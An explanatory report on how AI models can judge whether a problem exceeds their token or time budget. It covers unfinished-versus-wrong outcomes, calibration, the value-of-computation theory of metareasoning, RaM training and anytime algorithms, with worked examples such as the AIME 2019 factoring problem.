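# Teaching AI systems to recognize when a problem exceeds their computational budget

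## When a problem is too big for a budget

A computational budget limits the tokens, time, money or calls to outside tools that an AI system may use on one attempt at a problem. If the system recognizes, before it starts or partway through, that a problem needs more than its budget, it can decline the problem, stop early or ask for help. Otherwise it will use the whole budget and return nothing, or return a wrong answer that looks like any other. Researchers have studied the theory of how long a program should compute since the 1980s, but most experiments on whether language models can judge their own limits date from 2025 and 2026.

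### How a model spends its tokens

A large language model writes text one token at a time, and a token is roughly the size of a short word. Each token takes another round of computing, so the token count is the usual measure of a model's effort. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of working before the answer. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model uses this working to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop the approaches that fail.

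OpenAI says in its developer guide that the working can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per problem. It charges for all of them, even though customers never see the text. Customers of both companies have two controls. An effort setting guides how much the model thinks but does not enforce a limit. A token limit stops the text once the count reaches it, even in the middle of a calculation.

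The limit covers the working and the answer together, so a model can use all of it on the working. OpenAI then returns a response with the status "incomplete", which may contain no visible text, and still charges for it. The company advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens until they know what their problems need. Claude responses carry a label with the reason they ended, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate labels for finishing naturally, reaching the limit and filling the context window, the most text the model can handle at once. The operator therefore learns only afterwards that an attempt ran out of tokens.

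*Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of language models on questions of history and national credit, found that the reasoning model glm-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases under a fixed output limit. In the rest, deliberation had used up the limit before the answer was complete. With deliberation switched off, the model gave a complete answer in about 95% of cases.

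### Why the same model succeeds and then fails

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this remaining variation to server load. The server processes many users' requests in batches, and load changes the batch size, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and so slightly changes the rounding.

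Small differences grow because each token influences all the later ones. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows that changing one opening token ("Okay", "Let" or "To") led to large changes in the length and accuracy of answers to the same mathematics questions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on software repair tasks and found that runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, then followed different strategies to the end.

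The success rate is a useful measure of whether a model can solve a problem, because the answer is rarely a plain yes or no. It is the share of repeated attempts at the problem that the model gets right under fixed settings. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the success rate is p and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed, written pass^k, is p^k.

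These formulas apply to one problem at a time and give badly wrong results when applied to an average. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time on a single attempt. If its success rate were 69% on every task, then in eight attempts it would almost always pass at least once, and it would pass all eight about 5% of the time. It actually passed at least once 87% of the time and all eight times 44% of the time. Success rates must therefore differ widely between tasks. The model passes many of them nearly every time and almost never passes some others, which are the tasks of interest here.

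Identifying problems that are too big for a budget takes many attempts. *Bank-World* (2026) is a benchmark of 25 banking workflow tasks. In one of its two settings, Anthropic's Opus model failed eight tasks on all eight attempts. But a model with a true success rate of 30% on a task would fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time, so eight failures don't rule out a fair chance of success. A single failure is even weaker evidence. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, succeeded on about 52% of single attempts, but it solved 89% of the tasks at least once and only 11% every time.

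### Three outcomes, not two

A model with a budget of B tokens can finish with a right answer, finish with a wrong answer, or run out of tokens before it finishes. Call the probabilities of these outcomes R(B), W(B) and U(B), for right, wrong and unfinished, which add up to 1. If the limit only cuts the text off, raising it cannot increase U(B), and any decrease in U(B) is added to R(B), W(B) or both.

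The success rate under a budget, R(B), is the chance that the model finishes multiplied by the chance that it is right given that it has finished. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separates these two factors. Reporting only the second, R(B) / (R(B) + W(B)), can be very misleading.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, provide the counts to show it. They gave ten models 1,387 competition mathematics problems, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 4,096 tokens, as test data for CRATER, a statistical model that predicts the three probabilities. Three of the ten make the point, each with 13,870 attempts:

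| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Accuracy among finished | Accuracy among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12,235 | 285 | 1,350 | 97.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemma4 31B | 13,496 | 330 | 44 | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10,806 | 3,041 | 23 | 78.0% | 77.9% |

Qwen3.5 9B's solve rate is nine percentage points lower than Gemma4 31B's, but it scores slightly higher when only finished answers are counted. That score leaves out the attempts cut off by the limit, which are probably not a random sample. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), the questions that fine-tuned models failed to finish were also harder for the original model.

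Unfinished responses distort some accuracy scores much more than others. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of reasoning about people's preferences, 185 of 8,640 responses ran out of tokens. Accuracy was 83.5% over all responses and 85.3% over the finished ones. If all 185 had been right, accuracy would have been only 85.6%. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), up to a quarter of GPT-5's responses to a binary addition task ran out of tokens, depending on the input format. Excluding them would have raised accuracy by as much as 58 percentage points at some problem sizes.

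An unfinished attempt is a failure for someone who needs an answer and should count as one, but it should have its own column because the solution may be different. In the table, Qwen2.5 14B nearly always fails by giving a wrong answer, while Qwen3.5 9B fails mostly by running out of tokens. Raising the token limit often helps. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports rerunning 408 attempts, nearly all of which had hit a token limit, with the limit set to 64,000 tokens. Of these, 341 produced a valid, though not necessarily correct, answer.

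### One problem, three attempts

One problem Jiang and colleagues used is to find the least odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1. It was Problem 14 on the 2019 AIME I, an American high-school competition. The number has 27 digits, so the direct approach of dividing it by 3, 5, 7 and so on is tedious by hand. Art of Problem Solving's *2019 AIME I Problems/Problem 14* and Random Math's *problem 14* both give a shortcut.

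Suppose an odd prime p divides 2019^8 + 1. Then 2019^8 is one less than a multiple of p, so it leaves a remainder of −1 on division by p, and its square, 2019^16, leaves a remainder of 1. The smallest positive power of 2019 that leaves a remainder of 1 must have an exponent that divides 16. That exponent can't be 1, 2, 4 or 8, since 2019^8 would then leave 1 instead of −1, so it is 16. By Fermat's little theorem, 2019^(p−1) also leaves 1, so 16 divides p − 1. Therefore p has the form 16k + 1, and the two smallest primes of that form are 17 and 97.

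Checking 17 is quick. Modulo 17, 2019 is 13, and squaring three times gives −1, 1 and 1, so 2019^8 + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 and 17 is not a factor. Modulo 97, 2019 is −18, and squaring three times gives 33, 22 and −1, so 2019^8 + 1 is divisible by 97, which is the answer.

Jiang and colleagues show three attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with the same settings each time:

- One used the shortcut, checked the candidates and gave 97 after 1,478 tokens.
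- Another began with the same shortcut but slipped in the arithmetic. It took the remainder of 6,241 on division by 97 to be 13, when it is 33. That made it reject 97, and after 3,032 tokens it gave 353, which does not divide the number at all.
- The remaining attempt tested small primes one after another and was working on 43 when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. A search through every odd prime meets 43 as the thirteenth and 97 as the twenty-fourth.

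The outcome depends on the token limit. With 1,000 tokens, all three attempts would have been unfinished. With 2,000, one would have been right and two unfinished. With 3,500, one would have been right, one wrong and one unfinished. The researchers picked these three attempts as illustrations, so we can't infer the model's success rate from them. The wrong answer took twice as long as the right one.

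### What "beyond the budget" means

A problem exceeds a system's budget B when R(B), the system's chance of solving it correctly within that budget, is too low to make an attempt worthwhile. The threshold varies from case to case because it depends on the value of a correct answer and the resources the attempt would use.

Whether a problem is too big for a budget depends on the model as well as the problem and the budget. On the factoring problem, the sample responses from Gemma4 31B finish quickly and correctly, while those from the older Qwen2.5 models give wrong answers or reach the limit. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define difficulty as the least reasoning a particular model needs before it can produce the right answer. They also found that models often reason far past that point and sometimes abandon a right answer they had already reached.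 Response length is therefore a poor guide to a problem's difficulty, and asking a model to reason longer is different from raising its limit.

A model can lack an answer for reasons besides a limited budget, and these call for different responses. Some questions have no answer. If a user asks for the largest prime number, a good reply explains that there are infinitely many primes. Other questions depend on facts the model doesn't have. If a user asks when their train leaves, the model can't work out the station or the timetable by thinking longer, so it has to ask or look them up.

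A particular model will fail some problems however long it works, because it has no workable method or keeps repeating itself. The fine-tuned models in *Shared SFT Lessons* behaved this way on a set of hard science questions. Their accuracy levelled off well before the limit of about 20,000 tokens, while the original model's was still climbing. A different model might help in such cases, but a bigger budget would not. Other problems are beyond every current system and person, so handing them to a stronger system would not help either. Examples are an open conjecture in mathematics, or finding the factors of a product of two random 1,000-digit primes, for which no known method on ordinary computers is fast enough.

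These cases can look much the same from inside a failed attempt, since the model has used thousands of tokens without getting a result. It therefore needs to distinguish "I did not find a solution" from "there is no solution". The attempt that ended at 43 had found no odd prime factor, although one exists. An honest report at that point would list the primes it had ruled out, and that list would be only as reliable as the arithmetic behind it. (The attempt's last recorded line gives the remainder of 2019^8 on division by 43 as 14. The correct value is 41, but the error happens not to affect whether 43 is ruled out.) Running out of budget never proves that there is no solution. That requires an argument that covers every case, like the one showing that no odd prime outside the form 16k + 1 can be a factor.

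### How to score a model's judgment of itself

A model's in-advance confidence is the chance it gives itself of solving a problem before it starts. This confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated chances match how often it succeeds, so it should solve about 70% of the problems it rates at 70%. It discriminates well if it rates solvable problems above unsolvable ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem has a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

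The numbers below are invented. Three models are given ten problems each, and each model can solve four of the first five and one of the last five. Each attempts only the problems it estimates it has at least a 60% chance of solving. It abstains on the rest, which means it states that it is not giving an answer.

| Model | Stated chance, first five | Stated chance, last five | AUROC | Problems attempted | Selective accuracy |
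|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 5 | 80% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |
| C | 99% | 90% | 0.80 | 10 | 50% |

Selective accuracy is accuracy on only the problems a system chooses to answer. Model A is calibrated and discriminates well, so choosing which problems to answer raises its accuracy from 50% to 80%. Model B is also perfectly calibrated, since it does solve half of the problems, but its ratings don't help it choose between them. Model C ranks the problems exactly as A does but is so overconfident that it attempts them all.

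C's fault is much easier to fix than B's. Anyone with a record of C's past results could learn to read "99%" as 80% and "90%" as 20%, but no relabelling of B's estimates would produce a ranking. Selective accuracy also needs to be reported with the number of attempts, because a system that answers one easy question correctly and declines the rest scores 100%. Accuracy among finished answers has the same weakness, except that the token limit determines which answers are counted.

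To handle an oversized problem well, a system needs to make four judgments, and its chance of success is only one of them. It also has to estimate how many tokens or minutes the attempt is likely to take. During the attempt, it has to track how much of the budget is left. For example, a model testing primes one by one has about 1,100 tokens left at token 3,000, and it can use its pace so far to estimate whether that will be enough. Finally, it has to decide whether to start, continue, change method, stop, or hand the problem to a person or a stronger system. A model could get the first three judgments right and still keep working until it reaches the limit.

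## Deciding whether more thinking is worth its cost

A model that has estimated its chances of success, its likely token use and its remaining budget still has to decide whether to keep thinking. The theory of that decision, rational metareasoning, is decades older than language models. It treats each piece of thinking as an action that uses resources and has an expected benefit. Under this theory, a model should keep thinking only while the expected benefit outweighs the resources used.

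### Putting a price on thought

Under standard decision theory, an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The theory doesn't account for the work of finding that action. If thinking were free, this omission wouldn't matter, and the agent would never have a reason to stop thinking. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* sets out the traditional principle that free information never leaves a rational decision maker worse off, and that in apparent exceptions, learning isn't really free.

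The statistician I. J. Good, who published *Rational Decisions* in 1952, added the effort of reasoning to decision theory. As Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) explain in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Good distinguished Type I rationality, which follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of effort, from Type II rationality, which takes that effort into account. In 1968 he applied the idea to programs that search for moves in games.

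In a 1987 workshop paper, *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, developed a way for medical software to decide when to stop computing and act. In his example, an intensive-care system has to decide whether to start a costly treatment for a patient with breathing trouble, so it estimates the probability that the patient has a particular condition. The estimate gets more precise as the program runs, but the patient is gasping for breath in the meantime. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product rises to a peak and then falls, and the program should act at the peak, even though its estimate would go on improving.

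Urgency also affects which method is best. A slow simulation is better while there is time, but a cruder method that improves quickly at first is better once the patient's oxygen supply becomes critical. Horvitz's curves are sketches that illustrate this argument and are not based on measurements.

His follow-up, *Reasoning Under Varying and Uncertain Resource Constraints* (1988), deals with general urgency, fixed deadlines and deadlines unknown to the agent. Language models face all three, since each extra token costs money, a token limit is a deadline, and a user may lose patience at any moment.

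### The value of computation

The usual source for the modern formula is *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. They call the quantity the value of computation, or VOC. With slightly simpler notation than De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) use in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, it is:

VOC(c, b) = E[maxₐ EU(a | b′)] − maxₐ EU(a | b) − cost(c)

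- b is what the agent believes now, and c is the piece of thinking it is considering, such as another 4,000 tokens.
- b′ is what the agent will believe after c. It can't know this in advance, so E averages over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- EU(a | b) is the expected utility of action a given beliefs b, and maxₐ selects the best action. The actions can include declining the problem or handing it over.
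- cost(c) is the cost of the thinking, in the same units as utility.

The agent should carry out whichever computation has the highest VOC. If no computation has a positive VOC, it should stop thinking and act.

Suppose a model has an answer that is 60% likely to be right. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected utility of answering is the chance of being right. Each block of 4,000 tokens spent thinking reduces utility by 0.05. The first block would raise the chance to 68% and a second to 70%, so the model should think for one block and then answer.

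| Tokens spent | Chance of being right | Total cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 68% | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The first block has a VOC of 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, so the model should use it. The second has a VOC of 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, so the model should stop at 4,000 tokens. Using both blocks is no better than answering immediately. The decision also depends on how much a right answer is worth. If it were worth 3 and tokens cost the same, the second block would add 0.06 in value at a cost of 0.05, so the model should use it too.

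The eight points gained from the first block come entirely from cases where the model changes its answer. Suppose there are two candidates, A at 60% and B at 40%. There is an 80% chance that the new working supports A, raising it to 67.5%, and a 20% chance that it supports B, raising it to 70%. On average A is still 60% likely, as it must be if the model's beliefs are consistent. But the model can now answer B when B is more likely, so it is right 68% of the time. If the working could only move A to somewhere between 55% and 65%, the model would answer A regardless, and the tokens would be wasted unless its confidence affected some other choice, such as whether to answer at all.

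### When looking one step ahead fails

The formula above treats each computation as if it were the last. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) calls an agent that follows this formula "meta-greedy". Such an agent does the right thing if each computation adds less than the one before, but otherwise it stops too early.

In a variant of the example, the first block only sets up a method, leaving the chance of a right answer at 60%, and the second uses the method to reach 80%. If the model evaluates only one step ahead, the first block has a cost of 0.05 and no gain, so the model never starts, even though the two blocks together would gain 0.20 at a cost of 0.10.

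A metalevel Markov decision process models the choice between thinking more and acting now. An ordinary Markov decision process describes step-by-step choices in the world using states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. In the metalevel version, the states are the agent's beliefs, and the actions are the available computations plus one that means "stop and act". Each computation has a negative reward for the resources it uses, and stopping earns the expected utility of the best action available at that point.

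For a small problem like this one, the agent can work backwards from the end:

1. After both blocks it can only answer, which is worth 0.80.
2. After one block it can answer for 0.60, or continue for 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. It should continue.
3. At the start it can answer for 0.60, or think for 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. It should think.

The VOC of the first block is now 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, because it includes the benefit of continuing sensibly afterwards. It also depends on the budget. A limit of 4,000 tokens rules out the second block, so the right decision is to answer immediately.

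This method also measures the value of being able to stop early. Suppose the first block of thinking shows whether the model's approach will work, with even odds. The second block raises the chance of a right answer to 90% if the approach works and adds nothing otherwise. A model that always uses both blocks scores 0.75 on average, minus 0.10 for the thinking, for a net of 0.65. A model that uses the second block only when the first shows the approach will work also averages 0.75, but subtracts only 0.075 on average, for a net of 0.675. The gain of 0.025 comes from stopping halfway when the problem turns out to be too hard.

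One-step (meta-greedy) reasoning can fail even in very simple tasks. Callaway and colleagues tested a yes-or-no prediction that earns 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong, where each computation gives one piece of noisy evidence. Suppose the agent starts with no idea and its first piece of evidence makes "yes" two-thirds likely. A second piece can agree or produce a tie, but it can't make "no" the better guess, so it is worthless on its own. A meta-greedy agent therefore stops, however small the penalty for each piece. A better plan is to take a second piece, and then a third if there is a tie. This raises the expected reward before penalties from 0.33 to 0.40 and uses 1.33 extra pieces on average, so it is worthwhile whenever the penalty per piece is less than 0.05.

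### The cost of deciding

The analysis so far has ignored the computation a real system needs to decide whether to think. In the first example, the best policy beat answering immediately by 0.03, which is equivalent to 2,400 tokens. A model that used more than 2,400 tokens to decide whether to think would have done better to answer immediately. It could first decide whether that decision deserves so much thought, but this takes computation too, and so on without end. Horvitz acknowledged the problem in a 1987 footnote, writing that designers would have to limit metalevel effort by experience or rule of thumb. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (1990), which he wrote with Jack Breese, studies how to divide resources between planning the work and doing it.

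Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, formalized the regress for agents that must plan while the world changes around them, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They proved that finding the best schedule of thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to completion. They also explain why this result is no use in practice. Solving the scheduling problem still takes appreciably more computation than solving the original planning problem. Their construction may require running the planner to completion, which leaves no thinking to schedule, and it assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will progress.

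Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, concludes that an agent with a good reasoner will often do worse with perfect metareasoning than with none, because it can reach the same solution with less computation by solving the problem directly. A little metareasoning can work better than either. He compares this to training a neural network, where many quick, noisy updates usually work better than a few slow, exact ones.

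### How hard metareasoning can get

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that several basic versions of deciding whether more thinking is worthwhile are NP-hard or PSPACE-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and finding one would give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard, and probably harder.

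Conitzer and Sandholm started with the problem of dividing time among several problems. For example, a newspaper company has five hours overnight to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of computing time (a curve called a performance profile). With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for example by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, the whole plan changes, and the company should spend all of them on the third city to save 4. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard but with solutions that are easy to check, even when the savings are perfectly predictable. It becomes easy if every curve shows diminishing returns throughout, the same condition that makes one-step look-ahead safe. They point out that real algorithms often break this condition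 because they have a set-up phase with no improvement.

In another version, the system must choose which options to investigate. For example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, but has time for only some of the tests that would tell it where to dig. Choosing the first test is NP-hard even if each option allows at most one test and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1.

In the hardest version of the problem, a robot stands at the edge of a gap that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It must be certain which it is before doing anything except walking away. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because a "yes" proves that the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something into the gap and listening, although that test can never settle the question alone. Starting that way is worth 5/12, compared with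 1/3 for starting with either of the other tests. The best first test therefore depends on the budget, and finding the best sequence of tests is PSPACE-hard in general.

These are worst-case results, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning. The results also don't cover the simplest situation in this report, where a model has one problem, one method and a choice between continuing and stopping. Working backwards is fast in that case, but it requires knowing how the model's chance of success will change with more tokens. In practice the model has to estimate this, and a bad estimate can lead to worse decisions than a crude stopping rule.

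### Cheaper ways to decide

One response to the regress is to use an approximation that takes very little computation. Lin and colleagues estimate the value of each step of thinking as if it were the last, but they repeat the estimate after every step, so the agent can still think for a long time. Their planner uses upper and lower bounds on the cost of its current plan to predict how much another step would help. In simulations, the method did best where good metareasoning could help most. It would still fail on the example where two blocks of thinking are useful only together, because the estimate is negative at the start.

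Callaway and colleagues instead had a program learn when to stop. For every belief state, it calculates the value of one more computation, which is a lower limit on the benefit of thinking, and the value of knowing everything, which is an upper limit. It then combines the two with an estimate of future costs, using weights learned from practice runs. On the yes-or-no task, the learned policy scored at most 5.19% below the true optimum. It beat the meta-greedy policy by 20.3% on average at the costs where more than one piece of evidence was worth taking. When the cost per computation was high, the one-step value alone was enough to predict the true VOC, so looking further ahead mattered only when the cost was low. These were small problems with known probabilities, and the longest run allowed only 29 computations.

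A system meets the standard of bounded optimality if it uses the available strategy with the highest expected value, after a deduction for the computation it uses. Horvitz introduced the idea in 1987 as one of the properties he wanted from programs with limited resources. A simple rule such as "always think for 4,000 tokens, then answer" can meet this standard if no better strategy is available. The designer can compare strategies beforehand on the kinds of problem the system is likely to face, so the system doesn't have to decide at each step whether to keep thinking, then whether that decision is itself worth thinking about, and so on. The designer still has to search for the best strategy, and the result depends on how well they predict which problems will come up.

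### What an unfinished proof is worth

All these methods depend on partial work having some value. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, showed how to learn even from an unfinished proof, whose value is less obvious because a proof is either complete or not.

Their program checks whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises by searching for a counterexample, a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. If it finds one, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it searches everywhere and finds none, the conclusion does follow. Until then, every stretch of fruitless search is some evidence that there is no counterexample. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

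P(claim is true | no counterexample so far) = p / (p + q(1 − p))

Here p is the probability, before the search, that the claim is true, and q is the probability that the search would have found no counterexample so far if the claim were false.

Horvitz and Klein searched for counterexamples to the claims in 750 randomly generated logic problems. The claim was true in 30% of them. When it was false, the search had a 20% chance of getting through 40% of the possibilities without finding a counterexample. So if the program is 40% of the way through and has found nothing, the probability that the claim is true has risen from 0.30 to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.68. They then sorted the terms in each problem before searching, which made counterexamples turn up sooner. That cut the 20% to 8%, so finding nothing by the same point became stronger evidence for the claim and raised its probability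 to 0.84.

An agent can use these probabilities to decide whether to rely on the claim. If relying on it gains 1 when it is true and loses 1 when it is false, and doing nothing gains 0, the agent should rely on it when its probability of being true is above 50%. The agent therefore shouldn't rely on the claim at the start, but should after 40% of the search if it has to act then. Horvitz and Klein also derived the value of searching further before acting. They warn that checking one step at a time can miss the benefit of a longer search, as in the two-block example.

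The method requires knowing what fraction of the search is complete. This fraction could be calculated here because each problem had a fixed number of combinations to check. In richer logics the space can grow during the search, and Horvitz and Klein left that case to future work. A language model working on an open-ended problem usually can't calculate the fraction either, because it can count the tokens it has used but not the ideas it has left to try.

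### Training a language model on the value of computation

De Sabbata and colleagues turned the value of computation into a reward for training language models. Their method, RaM, scores a chain of reasoning by its benefit minus its cost:

reward = log P(right answer | question and reasoning) − log P(right answer | question alone) − γ × (number of tokens)

Both probabilities come from the model being trained, so the method needs no separate judge. The constant γ is the penalty per token. It was set to 0.1, so every ten tokens of reasoning must multiply the probability of the right answer by about 2.7 to offset the penalty.

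The researchers trained two small models from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 4,096 questions about grade-school science, common sense, grade-school mathematics and logical deduction. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four chains of reasoning per question, and the researchers trained the original model on the chains that scored above the average for their question. For comparison, they prompted the untrained models with worked examples, and also trained models with STaR, an earlier method that rewards correct answers and ignores length. The table gives averages over the four test sets, with accuracy on a rescaled measure.

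| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompting | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RaM | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RaM | 63.5% | 146 |

RaM used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger. Its accuracy gains over STaR were small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the cautious conclusion is that RaM saved tokens without losing accuracy on these tests. On a separate multiple-choice test that the models hadn't trained for, RaM used 28% to 36% fewer tokens. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.5%, but the larger model's fell from 40.2% to 36.4%.

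A model could also save tokens by writing less on every question, so the researchers compared easy questions, which the untrained model could answer without any reasoning, with hard ones, which it couldn't. After RaM training, the smaller model used 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% fewer after STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36% after either method. So only the smaller model provides evidence that RaM teaches a model to match its effort to the question, while the larger one seems to have become briefer on all questions.

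The experiment also didn't test whether a model can recognize a problem it can't solve. In theory, a model that maximizes this reward should write little on both trivial and impossible questions, because reasoning that can't raise the chance of a right answer only lowers the reward. We can't tell from the easy and hard groups whether that happened, since the hard group mixes questions that reasoning could solve with questions it couldn't. The reward also gave the models no credit for declining to answer.

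This early work used small models that reasoned for a few hundred tokens, while current reasoning models can use tens of thousands. De Sabbata and colleagues note that they tried only one training algorithm and didn't test agents, for which the reward would also need to penalize tool calls.

Related work in 2025 mostly used simpler ways to shorten reasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues cite Arora and Zanette, who added a length penalty to the usual reward for correct answers, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which let users set the amount of thinking. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe RaM as evidence that training on the value of computation can make a model adapt its effort, but observe that it tunes existing reasoning and adds no new way for the model to monitor itself. They propose a separate stage in which a system judges a task's difficulty and chooses a strategy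 before it starts writing. They also argue that a system must remember its earlier attempts if it is to give up for good reasons, such as repeated failures or too much total effort. They have not tested the design.

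## Algorithms that can be stopped at any time

To choose how long to think, a system needs a method that gives a usable answer when it stops, and a rough idea of how much that answer would improve with more time. The classical way to meet both needs is the anytime algorithm, a procedure that has an answer ready whenever it is stopped and tends to improve it with more time.

The name comes from Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. They describe a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the available time varies. The robot needs a method that copes with very little time and makes use of extra time. Dean and Boddy listed three properties of such a method:

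- The system can suspend and resume it at negligible cost.
- It returns some answer whenever the system stops it.
- Its answers improve with time in a well-behaved way.

Horvitz developed essentially the same idea under the name "flexible computation". *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the main problems in controlling a system that combines several of these algorithms.

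### A route that gets shorter

Suppose someone has five errands in a town with a square street grid and wants a short round trip from home. The post office is at (3, 0), meaning three blocks east and zero blocks north of home. The bank is at (6, 1), the chemist at (5, 4), the library at (2, 4) and the bakery at (0, 3). A simple program starts with the errands in the order they were written down. It then tries swapping each of the ten pairs of stops in turn (first and second, first and third, and so on) and keeps a swap only if it shortens the trip.

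| Swaps tried | Best order so far | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bank, bakery, chemist, post office, library | 38 |
| 1 | Bakery, bank, chemist, post office, library | 32 |
| 3 | Post office, bank, chemist, bakery, library | 26 |
| 9 | Post office, bank, chemist, bakery, library | 26 |
| 10 | Post office, bank, chemist, library, bakery | 20 |

Every row is a complete trip, so the person can use whichever one the program has reached when they need to leave. The last trip is the shortest possible, because the errands extend 6 blocks east and 4 north, and any round trip must therefore cover at least 2 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 20 blocks. The program doesn't calculate this minimum, so it would keep trying swaps. On other maps, it could get stuck with an order that no single swap improves, even though a better one exists.

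Progress was also uneven. The second swap failed, and so did the fourth through ninth. A program that stopped at its first failure would have returned the 32-block route.

### From a deadline to an expected quality

One run on one map doesn't reliably predict the next, so a designer can run the program on many typical problems and record the average quality of its answers after each amount of time. The resulting curve is called the performance profile. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) uses a fuller version that records the probability of each level of quality at each time. To get the expected quality at a deadline, the system multiplies each level by its probability at that time and adds the results.

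Suppose a planner starts with a usable default plan. In each second of computing, it has a 50% chance of finding a plan worth 100 points more, if it hasn't already found it. The expected gain is 50 points if the planner must stop after one second, 75 after two and 87.5 after three.

The same profile can set a time limit when there is no deadline. If each second costs 10 points, the net gain is 40 after one second, 55 after two, 57.5 after three and 53.75 after four, so the planner should run for three seconds. Hansen and Zilberstein call this the optimal fixed allocation, because the system sets the running time before the run and doesn't revise it.

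Dean and Boddy distinguished profiles that show steady improvement, improvement up to a ceiling, diminishing returns and "one-shot" improvement, where the method gives nothing until it finishes and then gives its full value. They judged one-shot methods adequate when the time available hardly varies, but gradual methods do better in many natural planning problems when it varies a lot.

### When the method needs to know its time in advance

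A contract algorithm must be given its running time at the start, and it may have no answer if it is stopped sooner. For example, a chess program might set its search depth to fit the time available and have no move to recommend until it has searched to that depth. An interruptible algorithm, like the errand program, does not need to be given its running time in advance.

*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) gives a simple way to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The system runs the algorithm for 1 second, then from scratch for 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the result of the longest finished run. Some of the time is lost to the shorter runs and to the last run, which is interrupted before it finishes.

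The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. Suppose the longest finished run took 2^k seconds, and the next one, of 2^(k+1) seconds, is about to end. The total time so far is just under:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k+1) = 2^(k+2) − 1 = 4 × 2^k − 1

When runs last 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, the longest finished run always took more than a quarter of the time elapsed. For example, an interruption just before 15 seconds stops the 8-second run, so the best available result comes from the 4-second run. If the system had known the deadline, it could have spent nearly all 15 seconds on a single run. A computer four times as fast would make up for the loss in every case.

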